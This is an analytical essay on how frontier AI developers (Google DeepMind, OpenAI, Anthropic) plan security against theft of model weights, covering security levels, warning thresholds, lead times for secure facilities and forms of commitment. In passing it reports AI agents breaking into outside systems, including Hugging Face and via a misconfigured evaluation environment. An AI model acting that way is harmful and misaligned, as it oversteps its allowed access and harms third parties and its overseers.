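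| Google DeepMind: AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress | Crime syndicates and insiders (SL3) | The same | The same |
| Google DeepMind: AI that can replace any of Google's AI research teams | Standard state operations (SL4), if the whole field adopts it | The same | The same |
| OpenAI: "High" capability | "External and internal adversaries", with no mention of states | Requires a list of security practices | Work starts once a model seems likely to cross |
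| OpenAI: "Critical" capability | Not specified | Halts development until it has specified a standard | For self-improving AI, "significant progress" on security investments by the High level |

### Google's levels and the reasons for them

Google's security levels follow RAND's numbering and aim for the same goals as the matching RAND levels, but Google doesn't adopt RAND's list of measures. Google also created its own Security Level 2+, which starts from RAND's SL2 and might add measures that don't require a new building: a team for insider risk, background checks for staff with sensitive access, isolated environments for processing untrusted data, and mock attacks that imitate the best-resourced hacking groups.

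The extra measures address much of an earlier criticism, whether or not Google intended them to. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) began recommending a security level for each of its thresholds. Later that year, Nevo, writing for the Institute for Progress, objected that Google would protect a model able to help cause mass casualties only to SL2. SL2 doesn't cover crime syndicates or insiders, but Version 3.1 adds protection against both.

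Google still calls its level 2+, although it covers crime syndicates and insiders, the attackers that define RAND's SL3. Google's goal is to "address risks" from these attackers, which is looser than RAND's goal of a system that can likely stop them. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI's team welcomed the higher standard but found that Google still relied on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

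Google gives a reason for each level, which makes its framework unusually easy to challenge. For weapons, it reasons that the people who would gain most from the model have few resources and so are unlikely to be able to steal it. But those people could get the model from someone else who stole it. A criminal group could sell the weights, or a disgruntled employee could post them online. Google itself writes that a leak could be "highly damaging".

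Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the model for cyberattacks. It expects defenders to adapt after a theft, partly by using AI for defence, and concludes that stronger security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. This reasoning holds if defenders know about the theft or already have AI as good as the stolen model. It is weaker against an intelligence service that copies the weights quietly and uses them on a few targets.

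The higher levels apply to AI that does AI research. Google recommends SL3 once a model has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, because a thief could use such a model to build stronger ones. It does not recommend a higher level because it expects the speed-up to come from many models built into how the company works, which would make the weights alone less useful to a thief.

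Google recommends SL4 for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the cost of employing the team. Someone who stole such a model and had enough computers could quickly reach capabilities far beyond it, against which there might be no effective defence. Google therefore wants "exceptional security" for these models, even if that substantially hinders innovation. It mentions isolating the weights and improving data-centre security, either of which could involve long-lead items, but gives little detail on either. The framework never mentions SL5, although a rival state has the most reason to mount a top-priority operation to steal this kind of model.

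### Security that depends on other developers

Google recommends SL4 on the condition that the frontier AI field adopts it "as a whole". It also considers its recommendations for lower security levels of limited use to society unless everyone follows them. For example, if four developers have equally capable models and only one implements SL4, a state can steal a model from one of the other three, and the developer that implemented SL4 has slowed its own research with little benefit to anyone else.

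This argument is much weaker when one developer is ahead, but Google makes no exception for that case. The first company to automate AI research may for a time have the only model that can do it, so a thief who failed to steal that model could not steal a similar one elsewhere. Strong security at that company would protect everyone while its lead lasted.

The condition is also a problem because lead times are long. If each company waits for the others to agree before it orders shielding or asks for different chips, all of them will finish years after the agreement. A company could avoid this delay by preparing alone and making only the restrictions on research depend on its competitors. Google's framework does not distinguish between preparations and restrictions on research.

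Google may also accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. If every developer used the first exception, each could comply by matching the others, and none would need to reach SL4.

The original framework was firmer on this point. In the 2024 text, which AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* summarises, Google said it would pause development or deployment, or add other safeguards, if protections weren't ready in time. Version 3.1 doesn't explicitly commit to a pause, and lists the conditions under which Google considers the remaining risk acceptable.

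Google's warning system gives too little notice to construct a secure building. Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each main threshold, to catch a model that might cross the main one before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google draws up a response plan, but it may wait to choose the specific protections until a model reaches the main threshold, so that they reflect the threats at that time. If full assessments happened every six months, for example, the alert would give about six months' warning. That would be enough time to activate SL5 in a finished building, if the SL5 Task Force meets its target, but not to construct the building.

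The SL3 threshold could serve as an earlier warning for SL4, because AI will presumably accelerate research before it automates it. But that acceleration also shortens the warning. If full automation is 24 months away at the old pace when a model crosses the SL3 threshold, and AI has doubled the pace, the developer has only 12 months. The expert Harris and Harris interviewed thought SL4 would take at least 18 to 24 months under early 2025 conditions. A developer already at SL3 might be quicker, but it would have to cut that time by a third to a half to reach SL4 before full automation.

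### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in one of them if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. High capability in any of the three triggers the same security requirements.

Most of those requirements would be familiar at any large technology company. OpenAI limits access to what each job needs, uses strong authentication, has several people approve changes to critical infrastructure, monitors its systems around the clock and hires outside auditors. It briefly mentions physical and data-centre security in a list of defensive layers. OpenAI aligns these practices with general security standards, including the NIST catalogue that Thiergart and colleagues adapted for SL5, but it does not say how much of that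 catalogue it applies.

In an essay for IFP, Nevo criticized OpenAI more harshly than Google, complaining that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures, benchmarks or processes, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. This was an overstatement, because in the version of the framework that Nevo quoted, OpenAI writes that it "will require" practices such as multi-factor authentication and independent audits. But Nevo was right about benchmarks. OpenAI doesn't specify which attackers these practices should stop, so an outsider can't tell whether a company that follows all of them is closer to SL2 or SL3. OpenAI also describes the appendix containing these practices as illustrative.

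A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It describes encrypted weights, multi-person approval, rate limits on access, and inspections of the sites that host the models. It sorts risks into tiers of severity, but lists the same security measures for every tier and sets no future security level to work towards. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

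OpenAI's framework contains no security standard for the Critical level. OpenAI commits instead to halt further development until it has specified one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, pointed out this gap soon after the new version appeared. The commitment to halt is strong, but engineers can't use it to decide what to order or build. Anthropic had the same difficulty with ASL-4.

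OpenAI recognises the timing problem in one place, its entry on AI self-improvement. It writes that large investments in safety research, operations and security must be in place when a model becomes Critical, so it will "need to have made significant progress" on them by the time a model is High. This is a preparation milestone tied to a capability instead of a date. A model counts as High here once its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

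The weakness is that "significant progress" is vague. OpenAI doesn't name the investments, put a sum on them or say who would judge the progress. One of its two tests for Critical also works only in hindsight, because it requires AI to have produced a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to have kept up that pace for several months. The other test, whether an AI agent is better than the best human research scientists, should give an earlier result if OpenAI can measure that.

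OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, can recommend long-term investments that upcoming models will need, and the company's leaders are responsible for providing resources. So the framework gives the group the job of raising the need for a secure building early enough to construct it, but doesn't require OpenAI to publish the recommendation.

### Twenty-five days with a Critical model

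OpenAI had to use the Critical level for the first time in 2026. It deployed its first model with High cyber capability in February, and on 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still under development.

The two levels were therefore about six months apart. This interval is approximate because one end is a release and the other is an internal finding, but it is the only one OpenAI has demonstrated in practice. Self-improvement may not progress at the same rate as cyber capability. If it did, a company that began a three-year programme on reaching High would finish two and a half years late.

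OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August, and by the next day it was introducing stricter controls, including isolated test environments and stronger protection and encryption of the weights. It paused work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI had begun some of this hardening earlier, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes a two-week pause in some training, new barriers between research systems and the internet, and "great cost and delays" to research. Monitoring alone used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

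On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large training run it had held back. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the model Critical and its safeguards good enough for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that it was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical.

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how strictly one reads it. The company let Astra work continue wherever it met the new controls, rather than halting it completely. Those controls were arguably the missing standard. But OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August it was still promising a revision, with no date, and it did not mention a new version when it designated Astra two weeks later.

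Even so, this is good evidence that a framework can affect what a company does, since OpenAI delayed an important model and accepted large costs while its framework called for stronger protection. Because all the work OpenAI reported took days or weeks, it is weak evidence that a framework can get slow work started. OpenAI could hardly have done anything else in August, as a building for Astra would have had to be started years earlier.

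OpenAI's safety case for the release also focused on people misusing Astra and on Astra acting without permission. It did not discuss theft by a state, although Astra would be very useful to an intelligence service because it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them by itself. Stronger isolation also helps against theft, but nothing in the announcement suggests that OpenAI tested the new controls against a state trying to break in.

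### Security plans outside the frameworks

A company may do its long-range planning outside its framework. In May 2024, for example, OpenAI published a research agenda for securing AI infrastructure that called for AI chips that keep weights encrypted until the chip loads them, stronger isolation between networks, and better physical security for data centres. These measures are much closer to long-lead items than the practices OpenAI requires for High models.

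The framework that followed eleven months later covers some of the same subjects. It requires isolated workloads, hardware-backed security and protection for data centres, but it does not mention the agenda or set a date for any item on it. OpenAI reported progress on isolation and on encrypting weights in August 2026, and attributed it to the Hugging Face incident and Astra's test results. The agenda identified the right work two years in advance, but OpenAI finished some of the quicker parts only in response to an emergency.

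OpenAI may also know a good deal about what SL5 would require, because its chief information security officer contributed to the draft SL5 standard. But its framework uses neither RAND's levels nor the SL5 Task Force's, so it does not oblige the company to act on that knowledge.

Amazon and Microsoft could probably design a secure AI facility faster than a developer that has never run a large security programme. But Amazon built its intelligence cloud because a customer wanted it, and Microsoft started its Secure Future Initiative because of a break-in. Both programmes would look the same if neither company had written a safety framework.

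### Inferring plans from silence

Google and OpenAI may have security plans with dates and budgets that they don't publish, since the details could help an attacker. Google DeepMind writes that its actual security may commonly exceed the levels it recommends. OpenAI describes its governance framework as the public summary of a safety and security framework required under the EU's code of practice. Under the code, companies are expected to state which attackers they defend against, so the unpublished text may well be more specific.

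A developer's silence is stronger evidence that it has no plan if developers with plans usually publish them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a 30 percent chance of having a multi-year security plan. If only one in five developers with such a plan would publish it, silence lowers the chance to about 26 percent (0.24 ÷ 0.94). If four in five would publish it, silence lowers the chance to about 8 percent (0.06 ÷ 0.76).

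The first figure is probably more accurate for the details of a building, and the second for whether a dated goal exists. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists former goals with their target and completion dates, so a developer can evidently publish this much without helping attackers. Google and OpenAI could do the same with a sentence such as "we will choose a site for isolated training by the end of 2027". They may have legal reasons not to, since California requires developers to comply with what they publish. Their silence is therefore modest evidence that they have no such goal, and very weak evidence about what they are building.

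Outsiders have a few other clues about developers' security plans. Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. Nevo was well placed to know after leading RAND's study, though a company could have made a plan since then or hidden one from RAND. Land purchases and power contracts are often public, but it is hard to tell from the road whether a hall has shielding.

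If outsiders found a plan, they would still have to work out what caused it, as with Google's move to Security Level 2+. The new level covers insiders and attackers outside government, both of which the EU's code requires companies to include in their security goals. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* treats Google's document as partly a way of meeting its regulatory obligations. Google may have raised its standard because of the code, because it had come to worry more about insiders, or because its security team had already put the measures in place. To tell which, outsiders would need to know when Google approved the money for each measure and what reason it gave at the time.

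## Whether commitments to distant targets help or harm

Karnofsky, who helped invent these commitments, has also made the best case against distant ones. When he explained why Anthropic dropped its promise about state attackers, he concluded that a forcing function works best when its target is "ambitious but achievable". He compared this to a five-kilometre race, which he runs faster when chasing his personal record than when chasing the world record. Anthropic's filters against weapons requests had an achievable target, but he thought security against states was not close to achievable in the time the company expected to have.

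He also thinks a company should only set targets it is unlikely to regret. If staff find a rule unreasonable, they may follow its wording but ignore its purpose. An expensive rule that brings little safety can also turn people against safety work in general.

He argues that no developer could be secure against states within about two years without something close to a pause. He also argues that a target so far out of reach encourages developers to try measures that are unlikely to work, puts pressure on staff to judge models less dangerous than they are, and favours guarding the weights over fixing the many ordinary weaknesses that help every attacker. All four claims are at least partly right, but they don't all count against the same kind of commitment.

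### Out of reach, or started too late

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026, so two years meant early 2028. Most other estimates support his view, including the one Harris and Harris collected, although Thiergart was more hopeful in 2025. Karnofsky is probably right about companies that want to keep doing research at full speed.

But the same fact can also support starting early. State-proof security could not be achieved in February 2026 partly because nobody had started working on it. A three-year programme begun in September 2023, when Anthropic published its first policy, would have finished in September 2026.

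Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its protections fell behind its models. The promise came early enough, but it didn't specify what to do first, and the slow work didn't begin. Karnofsky recalls that even then he thought it would be impossible to secure model weights against states if powerful AI came very soon. He expected companies to object to targets they couldn't meet, and hoped that those who agreed on the goal would start working and eventually "figure something out".

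A target's achievability also depends on its date, and Anthropic's old target had no fixed date. It fell due whenever a model crossed the threshold, so the same protection could be easy if that happened in 2035 and impossible if it happened in 2027. A fixed date solves this problem but creates another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme begun in January 2027 has a 20 percent chance of finishing within two years, 60 percent within three and 85 percent within four. The last column uses the first set of invented need dates from the discussion of timing.

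| Target date | Chance of meeting it | Chance that the need has not arisen by then |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 20 percent | 55 percent |
| January 2030 | 60 percent | 35 percent |
| January 2031 | 85 percent | 20 percent |

A manager who considers only achievability will choose 2031 and probably protect the models too late, while one who considers only the danger will choose 2029 and probably miss the date.

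The running comparison assumes that each second gained has value. Karnofsky thinks of AI safety this way. He values gradual improvement because he doesn't believe that companies must either adopt dramatically better protections or face near-certain disaster. This view suits defence against criminals, where each fixed weakness stops some attackers, better than it suits the construction of an isolated site, which protects nothing until it opens. But a site that opens six months late is far more useful than one that nobody began, so a target the company will probably miss can still be worth setting, provided that it doesn't carry a penalty that nobody believes will be enforced.

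### Long shots and missing milestones

Anthropic's later experience gives some idea of whether the trouble was the target's distance or the lack of steps towards it. Extreme security was about as remote under the new roadmap as under the old policy, but this time the company set a first step. According to *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of the roadmap's earlier wording, the company would choose one to three projects by 1 April 2026, and each should answer its main open questions within six months. Anthropic was "highly confident" of completing the first step. It chose two projects on time and had prototypes from both by October.

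A nearby milestone gave staff work they could do toward a target they had found daunting, which suggests that the target's distance was not the main problem. But Anthropic had dropped the threat of a pause at the same time, and its models' growing abilities were giving it other reasons to hurry, so this isn't a clean test.

The same project shows how an achievable milestone can go wrong. In February, April and May, the goal's wording included physical security controls to match the simulated isolated networks. In October, Anthropic counted the goal as broadly achieved after leaving the physical controls aside. The seven candidate projects listed in February included a trial of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk roles and a study of whether confidential computing could cover all of the company's model research. Both concern long-lead items, and Anthropic chose neither. It may have had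 good reasons, but a company that prefers steps it is sure of finishing will tend to put off the slowest ones.

Anthropic's policy has also become less useful for long-range planning. GovAI observed that the old version set out protections for two levels beyond current models, while version 3 does so only for the next level. GovAI also noted that the old description of the further level was too vague to build from. But an architect needs to know about that level, because models will have passed the next one by the time a building started now opens.

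### Pressure on the people who judge the models

The claim about risk assessment is the best supported of the four, because Karnofsky felt the pressure himself. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show that the danger was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the danger was high. As Karnofsky explained, pressure can do a lot of damage when the evidence is this ambiguous, because an honest team could defend either conclusion and a large penalty for one may determine which it reaches.

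This incentive to understate danger only applies to promises triggered by the company's own findings. If a developer promises to reserve a site by January 2028, nobody gains by describing a model as less dangerous, because the date stays the same. The size of the penalty also matters. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in 2026 even though its framework called for a halt, but that interruption lasted weeks. Nobody has yet seen a company make a finding that would delay it by years.

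Critics of version 3 accept that the pressure exists but propose a different remedy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz repeats the commenter aysja's argument that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure the capabilities that might trigger a pause, its experiment in governing itself has failed. On that view, the company should have let somebody else do the measuring instead of removing the pause as a consequence. Karnofsky thinks removing it will make the company's risk reports more honest, since no conclusion now automatically hurts the company.

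GovAI also saw a problem with the old policy's escape clause, which let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors lacked similar ones. If the company had kept its promise to pause and then used the clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little to the danger, even if they added a lot. GovAI had doubted that Anthropic would actually pause, and preferred an honest statement to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

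Version 3 doesn't remove the pressure entirely. Anthropic's remaining promise to delay no longer applies if a competitor is close behind, so the company benefits from judging that one is close. Karnofsky himself says that a company can hardly know what its rivals have built but not released, which leaves more room for wishful thinking than tests of the company's own models do.

### Guarding the weights or fixing everything else

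Karnofsky accepts some responsibility for the earlier emphasis on weights. His talk on why information security could decide the future of humanity comes first in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025). In 2026 he still called weight security extremely important, but he had a better sense of how hard it is to achieve against the strongest attackers. He doubted that it deserved priority over a less impressive level of security that covers more threats, including sabotage of a model during training.

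The events of that summer support his argument. Anthropic blamed its models' break-ins partly on "a failure of operational security". In the three incidents it disclosed in July, an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured and gave the models internet access. A shielded data centre at Anthropic would not have prevented this.

But the two kinds of work compete less than Karnofsky suggests. Hardening takes security engineers, while a new site mostly takes land, money, electricity and architects. If the security side of planning a site and negotiating with a chip maker occupies 10 people on a team of 200, that is 5 percent of the team. The two projects compete most when they need the same few specialists, as seems to have happened at Anthropic in the spring.

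Anthropic defends broad hardening by arguing that security depends on "the strength of the weakest link". Today the weakest link is probably something like an account with too much access. Once the company has fixed thousands of such problems, a state attacker will look for whatever weaknesses are left, which may well be in the building, the chips or the staff. The weakest-link argument is therefore a good reason to do the hardening first, but also to have the slow items under way by the time it is finished.

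### Goals that a company can revise

Mowshowitz's main complaint about version 3 is that it is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change the contents whenever it likes and decides for itself whether its safety arguments are strong enough, so others have to trust it. Mowshowitz also thinks the company should have firmly committed to staying physically able to pause. He worries that without preparation it won't even consider pausing.

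People who replied to Karnofsky online were often harsher. One reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. This commenter argued that a developer has not committed to pausing under a condition if it can change the condition at any time. Another had expected Anthropic to adjust its protections as it learned, but not to abandon the if-then rule, and said people had made career decisions because of that rule.

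Karnofsky answered that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change a great deal. He added that "we can revise anytime" poorly described a change that had taken him a year. His objection is fair for the February revision. But smaller changes seem to meet much less resistance, since Anthropic's published version history shows three new versions taking effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026.

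For slow construction, however, critics who want an unbreakable promise may be asking for more than they need. The finance department, the power company and the suppliers only need to believe for three years that the developer will go through with the project. A signed contract with a large cancellation fee gives them more reason to believe this than any policy statement, because the developer has to pay if its executives change their minds. A policy could therefore be modest and still useful if it committed the developer to signing such contracts by a certain date.

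### Whether a slowdown is really ruled out

Karnofsky's claim about two years has one exception, a pause, which he thought would be a bad idea for Anthropic to attempt alone. He thought companies close behind would treat it as an opportunity and the public would see it as a false alarm. In February, he did not believe any leading developer would slow down significantly because of a policy like this.

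In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI's capabilities were improving too fast for work on the risks to keep up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was holding back its newest model for six weeks and limiting its employees' use of it (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company may extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January.

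None of this shows that a company would stop for years. The six weeks are for improving misuse filters and model monitoring, not for protecting weights against a state. They are about 4 percent of a three-year building programme. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees and wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible while it tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. He believes making the risk very small would take many years.

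A slowdown would make early construction more valuable. Suppose a model worth a top-priority operation is 18 months away at the current pace. If the whole industry halves its pace, the model is 36 months away, and a site that takes three years to build will open just in time if construction begins today. If the developer waits to see whether the slowdown lasts, it wastes the extra time.

### The objection that SL5 would shut a developer down

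A more radical objection came up in an online exchange about a plan for AI safety. One participant argued that a developer whose AI had made its research ten times faster would need SL5, meaning that a top-priority Chinese operation would have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing over two years. Another, who had left a career in formal security, replied that no measures could give even 80 percent protection to a file in constant use. This participant added that security that strong, if possible at all, "would basically shut them down", and the lead would pass to a company that didn't attempt it.

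A commenter had often told clients or employers that only one measure would give them the assurance they wanted. Those clients or employers usually refused it, installed something much weaker and pretended it was equivalent. The commenter would rather plan for what happens after a theft, but doubted that companies would do that either, because it would mean admitting that their defences were likely to fail.

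Some of RAND's experts were just as pessimistic, so the objection deserves to be taken seriously. But an 80 percent chance of preventing theft for two years is a demanding standard. It allows about an 11 percent chance of theft a year (0.89 × 0.89 ≈ 0.8), whereas RAND asks only that an SL5 system could plausibly stop most such operations. A weaker defence can still be worthwhile if it delays theft by a year, because a model loses much of its value as newer ones appear.

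Whether SL5 would really shut down a developer depends on how much it would slow the developer's researchers. A company could survive a 10 percent slowdown, but at 70 percent the objection would be essentially correct. Anthropic has run workloads in its prototype to measure the slowdown but has not published the result. Until somebody publishes a measurement, the sensible commitment is to measure the slowdown and prepare the site, and to decide later whether to move in. The commenter's story about substitutes is also a good reason not to rely on promises of an outcome, since a company can usually find something cheaper and call it the same thing.

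### Five designs for one facility

Suppose a developer wants an isolated research facility in use by the end of 2029. The work takes three years, so it has to begin in January 2027. The developer plans to secure a site with enough power by September 2027, finish the shielding design by December, start building in spring 2028 and test the facility in the second half of 2029. A commitment could take at least five forms.

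The company could publish dates only for the long-lead items, here the site, the shielding and the chips, and set none for moving its researchers in. This answers most of Karnofsky's objections, because each step is achievable and no finding about a model triggers a penalty. Before setting its current goals, Anthropic asked the people involved whether they thought each one was doable, and a property team can answer that about a site. But the company might complete the cheap steps and stop at the expensive one. It could have land and a finished design by the end of 2027, truthfully report that it had met its first two deadlines, and then never sign the building contract. Publishing a date for signing the contract would also help, since most of the money is spent on construction.

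Developers could also promise inputs. GovAI suggested that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals, at fairly low cost. The developer in the example might reserve 20 engineers for the facility until it opens, or 60 engineer-years in all. If it lent them to an urgent project for four and a half months, the same length of time that Anthropic postponed its mock environment, the facility would lose 7.5 engineer-years, an eighth of the total. A published minimum would make that loss visible. But the company might assign its least experienced people, or treat the minimum as a maximum. It would also be right to break the promise in a real emergency, so the rule needs a deadline for the engineers' return.

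Conditional commitments address the fear of falling behind. The developer could promise to move its research into the facility if its three main rivals adopt similar protection. If each rival independently has a 70 percent chance of agreeing, there is only a 34 percent chance that all three will. The developer would also have trouble checking whether they had kept their word. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also says it wants a slower pace, but public support doesn't guarantee that a rival would adopt the protection or keep it in place.

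The condition could instead be the passage of a law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring leading developers to secure their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders, and to give a government agency the details on request. But if Congress passed such a law in January 2028 and the developer only then began its three-year programme, the facility would open in January 2031, a year late. Conditions therefore suit the decision to use the facility much better than the decision to build it.

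Outside verification would let the company keep the site secret and still prove that it exists. Johnson reported that Anthropic has already given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. A similar reviewer could read the building contract, count the engineers and publish only whether the project was on schedule. The reviewer would need to understand shielding and power supply, which people who test AI models may not. The company might also choose someone lenient. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's proposed answer to this "evaluator shopping", a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies. A foreign intelligence service could also recruit a reviewer, so the facility should have few reviewers and vet them as strictly as its own staff.

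Finally, the developer could promise to explain every missed date. Anthropic already does this, and its explanations have been informative. In the example, if the site slips from September 2027 to February 2028, the company would have to publish the reason and the new date. Each explanation may be reasonable, yet four successive delays of four and a half months would move the opening from the end of 2029 to the middle of 2031. The company could also drop a goal and explain why, as Anthropic did in October when it retired one about its models' behaviour. The rule would work better if each explanation had to include a new opening date for the whole facility, and if the board had to approve any delay that pushed it past 2029.
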